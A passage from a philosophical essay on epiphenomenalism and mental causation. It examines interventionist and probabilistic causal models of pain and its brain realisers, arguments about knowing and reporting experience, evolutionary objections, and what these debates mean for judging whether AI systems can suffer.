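Woodward defends the exception by analogy. Nobody can change total cholesterol while holding the levels of both kinds of cholesterol fixed, but it does not follow that total cholesterol has no effect on the heart. Another philosopher gives the example of a pigeon that pecks at red things. When it pecks at a scarlet object, it does so because the object is red, even though the object cannot stop being red while it stays scarlet. Medical researchers who give patients a drug likewise do not try to hold its chemical composition fixed while they vary the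 drug.

Baumgartner doubts that these analogies carry over. Total cholesterol is nothing over and above its two kinds, so the kinds cannot distort an experiment on the total. Philosophers who think that mental states have causal powers of their own believe that pain is something in addition to its realiser. On their account, the brain state is a second cause of withdrawal, which a careful experimenter would normally control for. This is a good objection to their view, but it has much less force against the more modest view that pain has effects only because its realisers do. On that view, pain is related to the brain state much as total cholesterol is to its two kinds.

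One might avoid the special exception by leaving the brain state out of the model and requiring interventions to be independent only of the remaining variables. But Baumgartner shows that this would also treat ordinary confounding as causation. In a model without the air pressure, setting the barometer's dial to match the pressure would count as a proper intervention, and the dial would count as a cause of storms.

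### Two graphs that no experiment can separate

An epiphenomenalist can accept every result of the revised experiment. One possible causal graph has arrows to withdrawal from both pain and the brain state, while another has an arrow only from the brain state. Their predictions differ for just one experiment, changing the pain while holding the brain state fixed, and supervenience makes that experiment impossible. Baumgartner points out that the graphs make the same predictions about every experiment anyone could perform, but that Woodward's revised definition always favours the one with the extra arrow.

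If this preference is a claim about the world, it assumes that epiphenomenalism is false rather than giving evidence against it. Woodward prefers to say that the two graphs represent the same causal structure, because no intervention distinguishes them. The extra arrow is then a drawing convention, and a convention of using as few arrows as possible would always favour the epiphenomenalist's graph.

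Suppose the brain state affects the hand only through activity in the motor cortex. Changing the pain while holding that activity fixed then makes no difference to the hand. By the revised definition, pain is therefore a direct cause of only the motor activity, and the extra arrow ends there. Beyond that point, pain's influence follows the same path as the brain state's.

The revised experiment can therefore show that people would withdraw their hands less often if they were not in pain, but not that pain contributes anything beyond what the brain state does. A definition of "epiphenomenal" has to specify which of these claims it is about. The first is more useful for most practical purposes, since a doctor who gives a painkiller does not need to know whether it works by removing the pain or by changing the brain state that realises it.

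Eronen and Brooks argue in *Interventionism and Supervenience* (2014) that the trouble comes from supervenience itself, and that bringing it into a theory of interventions is deeply problematic. In the pain example, changing the pain also changes the brain state. If dependence under intervention is the mark of causation, pain would seem to cause its own realiser, yet supervenience is supposed to be a relation other than causation.

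### Headaches, aspirin and an aluminium ladder

Kroedel, in *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, puts a mental state and its realiser into the same model and accepts that each depends on the other. The example is a headache that makes someone reach for an aspirin. U stands for the earlier condition of the body. P is 0 if no realiser of headaches is present, and otherwise has the number of the realiser. M is 1 if there is a headache, and P* is 1 if the hand moves towards the aspirin. The equations are:

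- U = 1
- P = 1 if U is 0 and M is 1, and otherwise P = M × U
- M = the smaller of P and 1
- P* = the smaller of P and 1

P appears in the equation for M, and M appears in the equation for P, so the graph has a loop. Without intervention, the equations have two solutions, one in which all four variables are 1 and another in which U is 1 and the rest are 0. Intervening to set M to 0 removes this ambiguity by replacing M's equation. Then P = 0 × 1 = 0 and hence P* = 0, which means the hand doesn't move.

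An ordinary equation makes the realiser change along with the headache here, so the definition of an intervention needs no exception. Kroedel holds that this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation if the effect comes later than the cause. The timing condition keeps the headache from counting as a cause of its own realiser, since the two occur at the same time. For simplicity, the model also assumes that every realiser of headaches would make the hand move.

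This approach makes it easy to be a cause. Suppose someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and gets a shock. The physical features that make the ladder opaque overlap with those that make it conduct electricity. If the ladder had not been opaque, it would not have conducted, and there would have been no shock. So the ladder's opacity counts as a cause of the shock. Kroedel accepts this, but denies that opacity *explains* the shock, because the shock does not depend on opacity when conductivity is held fixed. Mental causes pass this further test in the models Kroedel considers.

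The ladder example shows a drawback of letting realisers change. An intervention on a supervening state also brings about everything else that its realiser does. Suppose that the brain states that realise the feeling of pain also make information about the injury available for controlling the hand. The feeling could then be like the ladder's opacity, and the availability of the information like its conductivity. Testing this would require a brain state that realises one but not the other. If no such state is possible, the test that separates opacity from conductivity cannot be used here.

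### Loosening the tie between brain and mind

Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, first strengthen the exclusion argument. Woodward had proposed evaluating causal claims only in sets of variables that satisfy "independent fixability", where interventions can bring about any combination of the variables' values. This keeps pain and its realiser out of the same set. Gebharter and Sekatskaya use only such sets and still derive a contradiction from the assumption that a mental state has effects. By exchanging pain for its realiser in one set after another, they show that an intervention on pain must also cause a change in the brain state, which has its own causal path to the withdrawal. Their argument does not assume causal closure, so it also counts against dualists who accept that the mental supervenes on the physical.

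Their remedy is to weaken supervenience. In its strict form, a mental variable R supervenes on a physical variable x if and only if

- some value of x realises each value of R, and
- for every value of x there is a value r such that P(R = r | x) = 1.

Probabilistic supervenience keeps the first condition and replaces the second:

- for any two different values r and r′ of R, there is a value of x such that P(x | r) ≠ P(x | r′).

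In their example, there are four equally likely brain states, and the first of two mental states has probability 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, depending on the brain state. The first three brain states are compatible with either mental state, so an intervention could change the mental state while the brain stays in state 2, for example. The invariance test therefore applies to R as it does to the lamp. If the action's probability stayed the same under this intervention, R would be epiphenomenal for a substantial reason, but if it changed, R would contribute something that the brain state does not.

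A change in a physical action would conflict with causal closure if x includes all of the action's physical causes. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept this, and suggest that one could give up closure or hold that mental states influence only other mental states. To support the weaker relation, they point out that philosophers once believed that causes necessitate their effects, but many now accept causes that only change probabilities.

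A looser tie is possible, but recordings of a brain are poor evidence for one. They miss so much of the brain's state that they will almost always show a merely probabilistic relation to experience. To establish that the relation itself is probabilistic, one would have to find the same complete brain state with two different experiences. The second condition is very weak by itself, since it requires only a correlation. The indicator lamp satisfies it with respect to the sensor, although nobody would say that the lamp supervenes on the sensor, so the claim that the brain anchors the mind depends entirely on the word "realises".

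### A definition without interventions

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, define an epiphenomenon without mentioning interventions. Let x be the physical state on which a higher-level state X supervenes, v the remaining physical quantities, and t the time. X is an epiphenomenon if

x_{t+1}, v_{t+1} = p(x_t, v_t) and X_t = b(x_t)

The physical state develops by itself according to the law p, and X accompanies it. Pain fits this definition, where x is the brain state, X is the pain, and v includes the position of the hand.

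A lemma extends the definition to laws in which X does appear. In simplified form, one can replace X_t with b(x_t) wherever it occurs:

p(x_t, v_t, X_t) = p(x_t, v_t, b(x_t)) = p′(x_t, v_t)

The new law p′ no longer contains X, from which Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is causally impotent.

They reject interventions as a test because nobody can intervene on X without intervening on x at the same time. In their view, a cause must come before its effect and can affect it only through a mechanism that transmits the influence. They think relaxing the conditions on interventions, as Woodward does, would blur the difference between a cause and a quantity that is merely equivalent to another. For example, they treat an EEG, a recording of brain waves from the scalp, as a coarse summary of nerve impulses, so it cannot change unless the impulses do.

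Ohmura and colleagues also reject predictive gain as a test because X, like the lamp, can improve statistical forecasts without having any effect.

The definition classifies too much as epiphenomenal. The lemma works by substitution, but substitution also removed the relay from the machine's equations, and the relay was a cause. The definition also does not require b to discard any information. If b only renames each brain state, X is the same brain state under a new name, yet it still counts as an epiphenomenon. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that living things contain mechanisms that respond to coarse quantities such as temperature and acidity, but regard these as implementation details that do not bear on the debate.

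One proposal for escaping epiphenomenalism is an agent with a second set of states that does not supervene on x. These states are sequences of symbols that specify which equations the agent should try to make true. The sequences change according to their own law, and feedback then adjusts x until the equations hold. Because the sequences are not a function of x, one can change them without directly changing x, which changes later.

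Such an agent would have internal states with effects. But Ohmura and colleagues also say that one can be built without violating physical laws, so something physical has to store the sequences. If a modeller counts that store as part of x, the sequences become a function of x, which makes them epiphenomenal under the definition. So whether they are epiphenomenal depends on what the modeller includes in x, even though the agent is the same either way.

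### Either can go, but not both

The table of brain states shows directly why one cannot infer "no cause" from "can be left out". Given the brain state, pain adds nothing to a forecast of withdrawal:

P(A | x, R) = P(A | x)

Someone who knows that the brain is in state 1 puts the probability at 0.9, and learns nothing more from being told about the pain. But given the pain, the exact brain state adds nothing either:

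P(A | x, R) = P(A | R)

Someone who knows only that the person is in pain also puts the probability of withdrawal at 0.9, and learning whether the brain is in state 1 or state 2 does not change this. A model with either variable predicts withdrawal correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a model with neither.

We cannot infer that a variable has no effect from the fact that we can leave it out of the model. If we could, neither pain nor the brain state would affect withdrawal, since we can leave out either one. But the probability of withdrawal rises from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on their values, so at least one of them must affect it. Kim avoids this result because he picks out the brain state on other grounds, namely causal closure. Anyone who wants to exclude pain and keep the brain state needs some such premise, since nothing in the forecasts distinguishes the two.

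Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance describes this case more precisely. A variable Y is conditionally irrelevant to an effect, given X, if X makes a difference to the effect and so does Y when X is not held fixed, but once an intervention has set X, changes in Y that are compatible with that value of X make no difference. In the example, the brain state is conditionally irrelevant given pain. Moving the brain from state 1 to state 3 changes the probability of withdrawal, but moving it from state 1 to state 2 does not. A conditionally irrelevant variable makes a difference by definition, so one can leave it out of a forecast and still regard it as a cause.

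Pain is irrelevant given the brain state for a different reason. Pain cannot change while the brain stays in state 1, so there is nothing to test. If the probability of withdrawal were instead 0.95 in state 1 and 0.85 in state 2, the brain state would improve the forecast for someone who already knew about the pain, so it would no longer be irrelevant given pain. Pain would still add nothing to the forecast once the brain state was known, whatever the probabilities were. This follows from R = b(x) alone, just as a probe's reading added nothing once the researchers had recorded all the activations. Being able to leave pain out is therefore not evidence about what pain does.

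Gebharter and Sekatskaya mention an account by List and Menzies that reverses the exclusion argument, so that a mental cause can exclude the physical one. In the example, one might say that pain makes the difference, because it does not matter which of its realisers is present. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, Woodward (2014) defends a treatment that differs in some respects from theirs. Conditional irrelevance itself gives no reason to exclude either variable, since the irrelevant one is still a cause.

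But the example does not prove that pain is a cause. A lamp that always matched the sensor would show the same pattern. An experimenter could find out whether the lamp was a cause by cutting its wire, but could not separate pain from its realiser in this way.

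## Experience with no physical effects: what leaving it out of the model shows

Some philosophers hold that an experience such as pain is distinct from the brain and has no effect on anything physical. They think brain states cause it through a law of nature that could have been different. This view is epiphenomenalism about experience, which Huxley illustrated with the bell of a clock.

The philosopher Frank Jackson gave a well-known argument for epiphenomenalism in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Mary is a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees a colour for the first time, she seems to learn something. She already had all the physical information, so what she learns must be another kind of information.

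Mary's case supports only the claim that experience is distinct from the brain. The claim that experience has no effects comes from the causal closure of the physical, which is also a premise of Kim's exclusion argument. Closure rules out even the slight changes that Descartes thought non-physical events could make to the shape of the pineal gland in the brain. If anything moved the gland without a physical force, the physical account of motion would be false.

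With P for the brain state, R for the experience and A for the behaviour, the view has the same graph as the indicator lamp:

R ← P → A

R has no outgoing arrows, so the proof of omission applies. Deleting R leaves the probabilities of P and A unchanged, with or without interventions on P.

For states that supervene on the brain, the invariance test was empty because no intervention could change the experience alone. It is not empty here, because if the laws linking brain and experience could have been different, the same brain state without the pain is at least possible. But nobody knows how to add or remove an experience without changing the brain, so the view assumes the invariance, and no experiment has shown it.

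Some indirect evidence suggests that experience has no physical effects. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) notes that current physics describes living creatures very well, so any influence of consciousness on matter would have to be very subtle. Kent still gives a probability of 0.2 to new dynamical laws connected with consciousness. He lists experiments that might reveal them, including searches for anomalous outputs from quantum computers and tests in which widely separated people directly observe quantum measurements. A positive result could show that the graph needs an arrow from R to something physical.

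### Georgiev's subtraction

Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, derives the lack of effects as a theorem. Let Φ(t) be the state of the brain at time t, W(t) the state of the surrounding world and Ψ(t) the conscious mind. The theorem has two premises:

- The brain produces the mind at every moment, but the two are distinct.
- Ordinary differential equations govern Φ(t) and W(t), and these equations contain only physical quantities.

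Georgiev calls this combination "classical functionalism", although "functionalism" usually means that a mental state is defined by its causal role.

Given the initial states Φ(0) and W(0), the equations determine all later states of the brain and the world. Georgiev compares a brain that produces experiences (case 1) with one that does not (case 2) and subtracts the results:

Φ_case 1(t) − Φ_case 2(t) = 0

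W_case 1(t) − W_case 2(t) = 0

The difference is the causal effect of experience, which is therefore zero.

The calculation is correct, but the second premise already contains the result. Both cases use the same equations, and Ψ does not appear in them. The relay's variable also disappeared from the machine's equation after substitution, although the relay is a cause. Finding the relay's effect requires asking how the equations would change if the relay were missing. Georgiev stipulates that the equations stay the same when experience is missing, which an epiphenomenalist believes and an opponent denies.

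Georgiev himself rejects epiphenomenalism. He argues that conscious minds evolved by natural selection and could not have done so without affecting the physical world. He also points to people who learn to control a robotic arm through electrodes in the brain, which he thinks would be impossible if their minds had no effects. He therefore concludes that classical functionalism is false and proposes that the mind is the quantum state of the brain. An epiphenomenalist would accept the theorem and reply that the same neurons produce both the conscious wish to move the arm and the signals that move it. The theorem shows that its premises are incompatible with experience having physical effects, but it gives no reason to reject the premises rather than the effects, or the reverse.

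### Prediction, belief and existence

If experience makes no difference to the equations, we still need separate arguments to conclude that it is unnecessary for predicting action, that we have no reason to believe in it, or that it does not exist.

The claim about prediction holds for anyone who knows the complete brain state. A forecaster who knows less might seem to need the experience as a proxy for what they don't know, as the brain wave was a proxy for the hidden coin.

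But on this view nobody could use the experience in a forecast, because writing or speaking a forecast is a physical act, which the pain cannot influence. The indicator lamp could serve as a proxy because its light reached the observer's eye, whereas the forecaster's brain can respond to signals from P but not to the pain itself. Effect-free experience is therefore unnecessary for any written forecast, even one based on an incomplete recording of the brain.

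Leaving experience out of the model does not show that we have no reason to believe in it. We can leave the lamp out of a model of the machine and still know that it exists, because we can look at it. Epiphenomenalists likewise think they know about their own pain because they feel it, not because they infer it from their behaviour. Kent adds that all our evidence for physical theories comes to us through consciousness. This answer works only if we can know about something that has no effects, which critics dispute.

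The step to non-existence fails for a simpler reason. Every finite graph without loops has at least one variable with no outgoing arrows. If we follow the arrows from any variable, we never meet the same variable twice, so we must eventually run out of arrows to follow.

A reader pointed out that deleting events from our picture of the universe because they have no effects could lead us to delete everything, in a discussion of *Causal Reference* (2012), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about which parts of the world we can meaningfully talk about. Suppose the universe contains finitely many events and no causal loops. Its last events have no effects, so we would delete them. The events just before them would then have no effects, and we would have to delete those too. Repeating the step would delete everything. In the model of the machine, we would delete the lamp and the action,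 then the sensor, and nothing would be left.

The deletion stops if we first specify the variables whose probability we want, as Shachter's definition of a barren node does. To predict the action, we can delete the lamp but must keep the action and the sensor, which has an arrow to the action. To predict the lamp, we keep the lamp and delete the action. In the same way, we can omit pain from a model of what people do, but a model of what they feel must include pain and can omit their behaviour.

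The deletion rule is a rule for simplifying models, so it is not evidence that the universe is infinite, even though an infinite universe might save the rule by giving every event further effects.

We can also have good reasons to believe in something that will never affect us. Yudkowsky's example is a spaceship that has travelled too far away for us to observe. We saw people build the ship, and our observations support the law that matter does not vanish. This implies that the ship still exists, and a theory that denied it would need an exception to this law. Experience with no physical effects lacks this kind of support because known physical laws do not imply it, so an epiphenomenalist has to add laws that link brain states to experiences.

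### Knowing and speaking about experience

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could know about experiences with no physical effects. He imagines a computer program that simulates balls bouncing off one another, with shadows that follow the balls but never affect them. The programmer knows about the shadows because they appear on the screen. Someone made of balls inside the simulation could never find out about them, because observing something requires being affected by it.

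Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone inside could refer to the shadows. Suppose the programmer adds two variables that affect nothing. Whenever Yudkowsky sneezes, one switches to the second of its two possible values and the other switches to the first. If he wonders whether a variable changes to 1 when he sneezes, nothing makes his thought about one of these variables rather than the other. Our thoughts about the sun do not have this problem, because we can trace brightness and warmth to the sun as their cause.

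The brain, which forms hypotheses and moves the lips, receives no input from experiences that have no physical effects. Yudkowsky concludes that when someone says such experiences exist, the words are meaningless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the related objection about knowledge the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism. If pain does not cause anyone to say "I am in terrible pain", it seems that people would say it whether or not they were in pain. Their words would then be no evidence of pain, even to themselves. Epiphenomenalists would also argue for their view in the same words even if nobody had ever felt anything.

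The philosopher William Robinson replies that the words can be evidence of pain because both have the same cause. He compares epiphenomenalism with the ordinary view, on which pain causes a brain event, which causes a second brain event, which produces the words. On the ordinary view, the pain does not directly cause the second event, and nothing in that event records how it came about. Robinson suggests that the second event conveys knowledge of the pain because it would not have occurred unless the pain had. If the brain state P causes both the pain and the words, the words also would not have occurred unless the pain had.

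By the earlier figures, the machine's lamp is lit 41 per cent of the time overall, but 72.5 per cent of the time when the machine acts. An observer can therefore learn about the lamp from the action, although the lamp does not affect the action.

Robinson and his critics mean different things by "without the pain". If the pain is absent because P is absent, the person usually doesn't say the words. If someone could remove the pain and leave P in place, the person would still say them. Evidence depends on what normally happens, so Robinson's reply succeeds if we already know that P causes pain. We know that the sensor drives the lamp because we can observe both, but it is less clear how an epiphenomenalist could know the corresponding law about pain.

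The philosopher Michael Pauen made this argument in 2006. Epiphenomenalists accept that a world could have our physical laws but no laws linking brain states to experiences. To show that our world has such linking laws, they would have to remember which experiences had accompanied which brain states. But on their view experiences leave no trace in the brain, so physical memories would be the same in both worlds.

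Alexander Staudacher answered that Pauen's challenge resembles asking someone to prove that they are not a brain in a vat, which we do not expect physicists to do before they do physics. One can also raise similar doubts about other theories. For example, pain might be identical to a brain property combined with a phase of the moon, while memory depends only on the brain property. Staudacher is right that no theory has to rule out every such possibility. But believing in tables at least helps us explain why we see and touch them, whereas laws about experiences with no physical effects do not help explain anything people say or do.

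Epiphenomenalists can also appeal to the way people learn words for sensations. A child hears adults say "red" around red things. These things cause a type of brain event that also causes a certain sensation, and the child's brain learns to connect that type of event with the word. Later, the same type of event makes the child say "red", so in normal conditions the child says the word while having the right kind of sensation. This also suggests an answer to the puzzle about sneezes. "Red" could refer to whatever sensation red things normally cause in the speaker, provided there is only one.

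David Chalmers replies that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that an experience is part of the belief about it, so it can justify the belief without causing it. This would explain how people can know about their own pain, but not why their words are true, and Yudkowsky demands an explanation of this "miraculous accuracy". Only the physical part of the belief can move the lips, so a person with the same brain but no experiences would say the same things without justification.

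He also claims that the unexplained correlation would violate the Markov condition, which requires a variable's direct causes to screen it off from everything that is not its effect. But the graph R ← P → A meets this condition, since P screens off the pain from the words. The graph does not explain why P causes pain rather than, say, a tickle.

This question would remain even if experience had effects. Russellian monists hold that physics describes only the structure of matter and that experience belongs to matter's inner nature. On some versions of this view, experience helps cause everything people do. But someone could still be physically identical to us and experience grey where we experience red. That person would talk about red exactly as we do, so a causal arrow from experience to speech does not guarantee that reports match experiences.

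The match between pain and reports of pain need not be mysterious either, even if the causal model has no arrow from one to the other. Suppose that only the electrons in a computer have effects, and that the bishop in a computer chess game has none. The fit between the program's moves and the bishop's position would still not be puzzling, because someone who understood the program could work out the position from the state of the chip. If we could work out in the same way why a brain state is painful, reports of pain would be no more puzzling than the program's moves, whether or not we count pain as a cause.

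David Lewis made a related point in 1988 about the taste of Vegemite. If all the physical facts are compatible with two possibilities for what it is like to taste it, then it makes no physical difference which one is true. Lewis argued that this holds even if the experience of tasting has physical effects. He assumed that epiphenomenalism is false and took the result as a reason to reject the extra information that Jackson's argument requires.

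The objection from reports is therefore strongest against views on which the physical facts do not explain which experience occurs. Jackson's epiphenomenalism is one such view, but some views on which experience has effects face the same problem.

### Pleasure, pain and natural selection

The evolutionary argument has a similar structure. In *Are We Automata?* (1879), William James argued that our feelings fit our needs too well to have no effects. *Quanta and Qualia* (Kent, 2016) develops the argument in two parts, one of which concerns what we are conscious of. If experience has no effects, evolution doesn't explain why it would contain information that helps us survive. An animal could escape a tiger equally well if it were aware of nothing, or only of some irrelevant physical property of its kneecaps.

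Epiphenomenalists reply that natural selection acts on the neural causes of behaviour. An animal that escapes tigers needs neurons that carry information about tigers. If these neurons also cause experiences, it is unsurprising that the experiences contain the same information. This also replies to Georgiev, since brains that produce consciousness can evolve because of what the brains do.

The other part of the argument is harder to answer. Eating, drinking and friendship are usually pleasant and good for survival, while injury and severe thirst are unpleasant and bad for it. If feelings have no effects, animals would have behaved the same way even if eating had been painful and injury pleasant, so natural selection could not have favoured the match between how things feel and how they affect survival.

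Robinson answers by distinguishing a sensory system in the brain, which responds to stimuli, from a reward system, which makes an animal continue or repeat what it is doing. Selection can act on both, and in a successful animal they have to work together. Robinson then defines pleasure as whatever effect events in the reward system have in consciousness. Pleasure accompanies useful activities because they trigger those events.

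The coincidence is much smaller if one law connects all reward events to the same kind of feeling. Suppose instead that a separate coin toss determined whether each of ten activities felt pleasant or unpleasant. The chance that all ten feelings would fit the animal's needs would be 1 in 1,024. With a single law that could equally well have connected reward events to the opposite kind of feeling, the chance is 1 in 2.

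But Robinson's definition settles only what the word "pleasure" refers to. James could still ask why reward events cause a feeling we welcome rather than one we would hate. Answering that this is simply a law of nature accepts the arrangement without explaining it.

Kent concluded in 2016 that consciousness is not an epiphenomenon, but immediately raised a difficulty for this view. If someone wrote down equations by which conscious states act on matter, the equations would seem to work equally well if we swapped the labels "painful" and "pleasurable". Ten years later, he writes that he is still struggling even to sketch a theory that gives consciousness effects and explains why it suits our needs. Giving experience effects is therefore not enough to solve James's problem, because the theory also has to explain why a state with those effects feels the way it does.

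### What a theory of consciousness has to predict

Some researchers want to exclude experience with no physical effects by setting a standard for scientific theories. In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025, revised 2026) require every concept in a theory of consciousness to help explain how a system produces its behaviour. They call a concept that merely accompanies the explanation "theoretically ineffective". The paper's earlier title, *Why Consciousness Should Explain Physical Phenomena*, stated the requirement more directly.

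The standard applies to theories, not to experience itself. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi point out that the symbol m in a physics equation represents mass but does not weigh anything. Similarly, a term in a theory of consciousness is not an experience. They take no position on the felt quality of experience considered in isolation, so their standard does not rule out experiences that have no effects.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's own model works like the agent of Ohmura and colleagues, in which feedback makes chosen equations hold. They assume that consciousness influences the choice of equations and so indirectly influences the neurons. They compare this choice to attention. Because they built these effects into the model, it shows what a theory that meets the standard could look like, but not that consciousness has these effects in people.

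The standard requires the theory to explain only behaviour. Someone who wants a theory of experience may want it to explain experience itself, and a theory cannot omit what it is supposed to explain. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi have a practical reason for their choice, which is that if a concept makes no difference to the behaviour a theory predicts, it is unclear how anyone could test whether the concept is right. Pauen raised the same difficulty for laws linking brain states to experiences that have no effects.

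Supporters of integrated information theory reject behaviour as the standard for consciousness. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) define consciousness as subjective experience, not as a function that the brain performs. They start from properties they consider essential to every experience, such as unity and definite borders, and infer what a physical system must be like to have experiences. They conclude that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does.

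A person looking at a screen that is blank except for a single dot can turn their eyes to the dot, and a machine can point a camera at it just as well. But the person also experiences an extended space with countless places in it, near and far from the dot. Albantakis and Tononi see no reason to attribute this experience to the machine if nothing inside it could account for the structure of the space.

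They also argue that systems with the same behaviour can differ in consciousness. On their theory, a conscious system must have feedback, because its parts must constrain one another as a whole. But a system without feedback can in principle carry out any computation that one with feedback can, though building it would often be impractical. Such a system could therefore behave like a person without experiencing anything.

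This does not make experience a variable with no effects. Albantakis and Tononi hold that existing in physical terms means having causal power, that a conscious system has causal power over itself, and that its experience corresponds to this internal causal structure. Removing the feedback loops from a brain would presumably change what the person does, unless something else took over their function. The loops are more like the relay than the lamp, because they have effects inside the system even though someone who knows how the whole system responds to every input can predict its behaviour without them.

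Ohmura and Kuniyoshi object that it is unclear what such a structure explains if it is independent of the mechanisms that generate behaviour. Albantakis and Tononi answer that predicting behaviour is not the same as understanding experience. The reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory depend heavily on the choice of essential properties, which they draw from experience and cannot confirm from behaviour.

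### Pain without effects

The choice of target also matters for ethics. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, discuss what makes a being a moral patient, one that matters morally for its own sake. They set out a simple argument that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is enough: suffering is contrary to the interests of any being that can experience it, and we owe it to such beings to reduce their suffering where we can. The view that sentience is enough is sometimes called "philosophical orthodoxy". It is more controversial whether consciousness without good or bad feelings is enough.

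No step in the argument for sentience is about what suffering causes. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is bad for the person even if it has no effects. This is compatible with the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants, since people want not to feel pain, whatever its effects. But if pain is bad only because it disturbs sleep, breaks concentration or keeps people from their plans, it does no additional harm on the epiphenomenalist's graph, where the brain state causes all of these effects.

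What makes an experience feel bad may also matter. Butlin and Lappas mention the proposal that such experiences have evaluative content, meaning they represent something as good or bad. If a state could have this content only because of its effects, a state with no effects could not feel bad in this way. An epiphenomenalist would then have to say that the content does not depend on effects, or that pain feels bad for some other reason.

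Suppose a drug acted on the brain so that patients no longer felt pain but still groaned, limped and asked for help exactly as before. A trial that recorded only their behaviour would show no benefit. If what matters is how pain feels, the drug would have removed what made the pain bad. A model of the patients' behaviour could leave out their pain and predict that behaviour equally well, but a doctor who relied on the model to decide whether to give the drug would overlook the reason for giving it.

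We could not learn from behaviour alone whether the drug had worked. More generally, suppose we do not know whether a certain brain state causes pain or no experience at all. If pain has no effects, everything the person says and does is equally probable under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' theorem, observing the behaviour does not change the odds between them. Behaviour can still be evidence of the brain state, and therefore of pain if we already know that this brain state causes pain.

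Robinson thinks we can get such evidence about other people from their bodies. Other people are built like us, so they probably feel pain when they are injured in ways that would hurt us. He considers this inference from similar causes to similar effects safer than the usual inference from behaviour back to a mental cause, because very different causes can produce very similar behaviour. His inference starts from one's own case, so it still assumes that one can know about one's own pain and what causes it.

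It also becomes weaker for beings that are built differently. Albantakis and Tononi hold that a conventional computer would remain unconscious even if it simulated human behaviour or a brain's activity in extraordinary detail, but that a silicon brain could be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to ours. Someone who accepted this would have to examine the hardware to find out whether a machine can suffer, because asking the machine would not settle the question.
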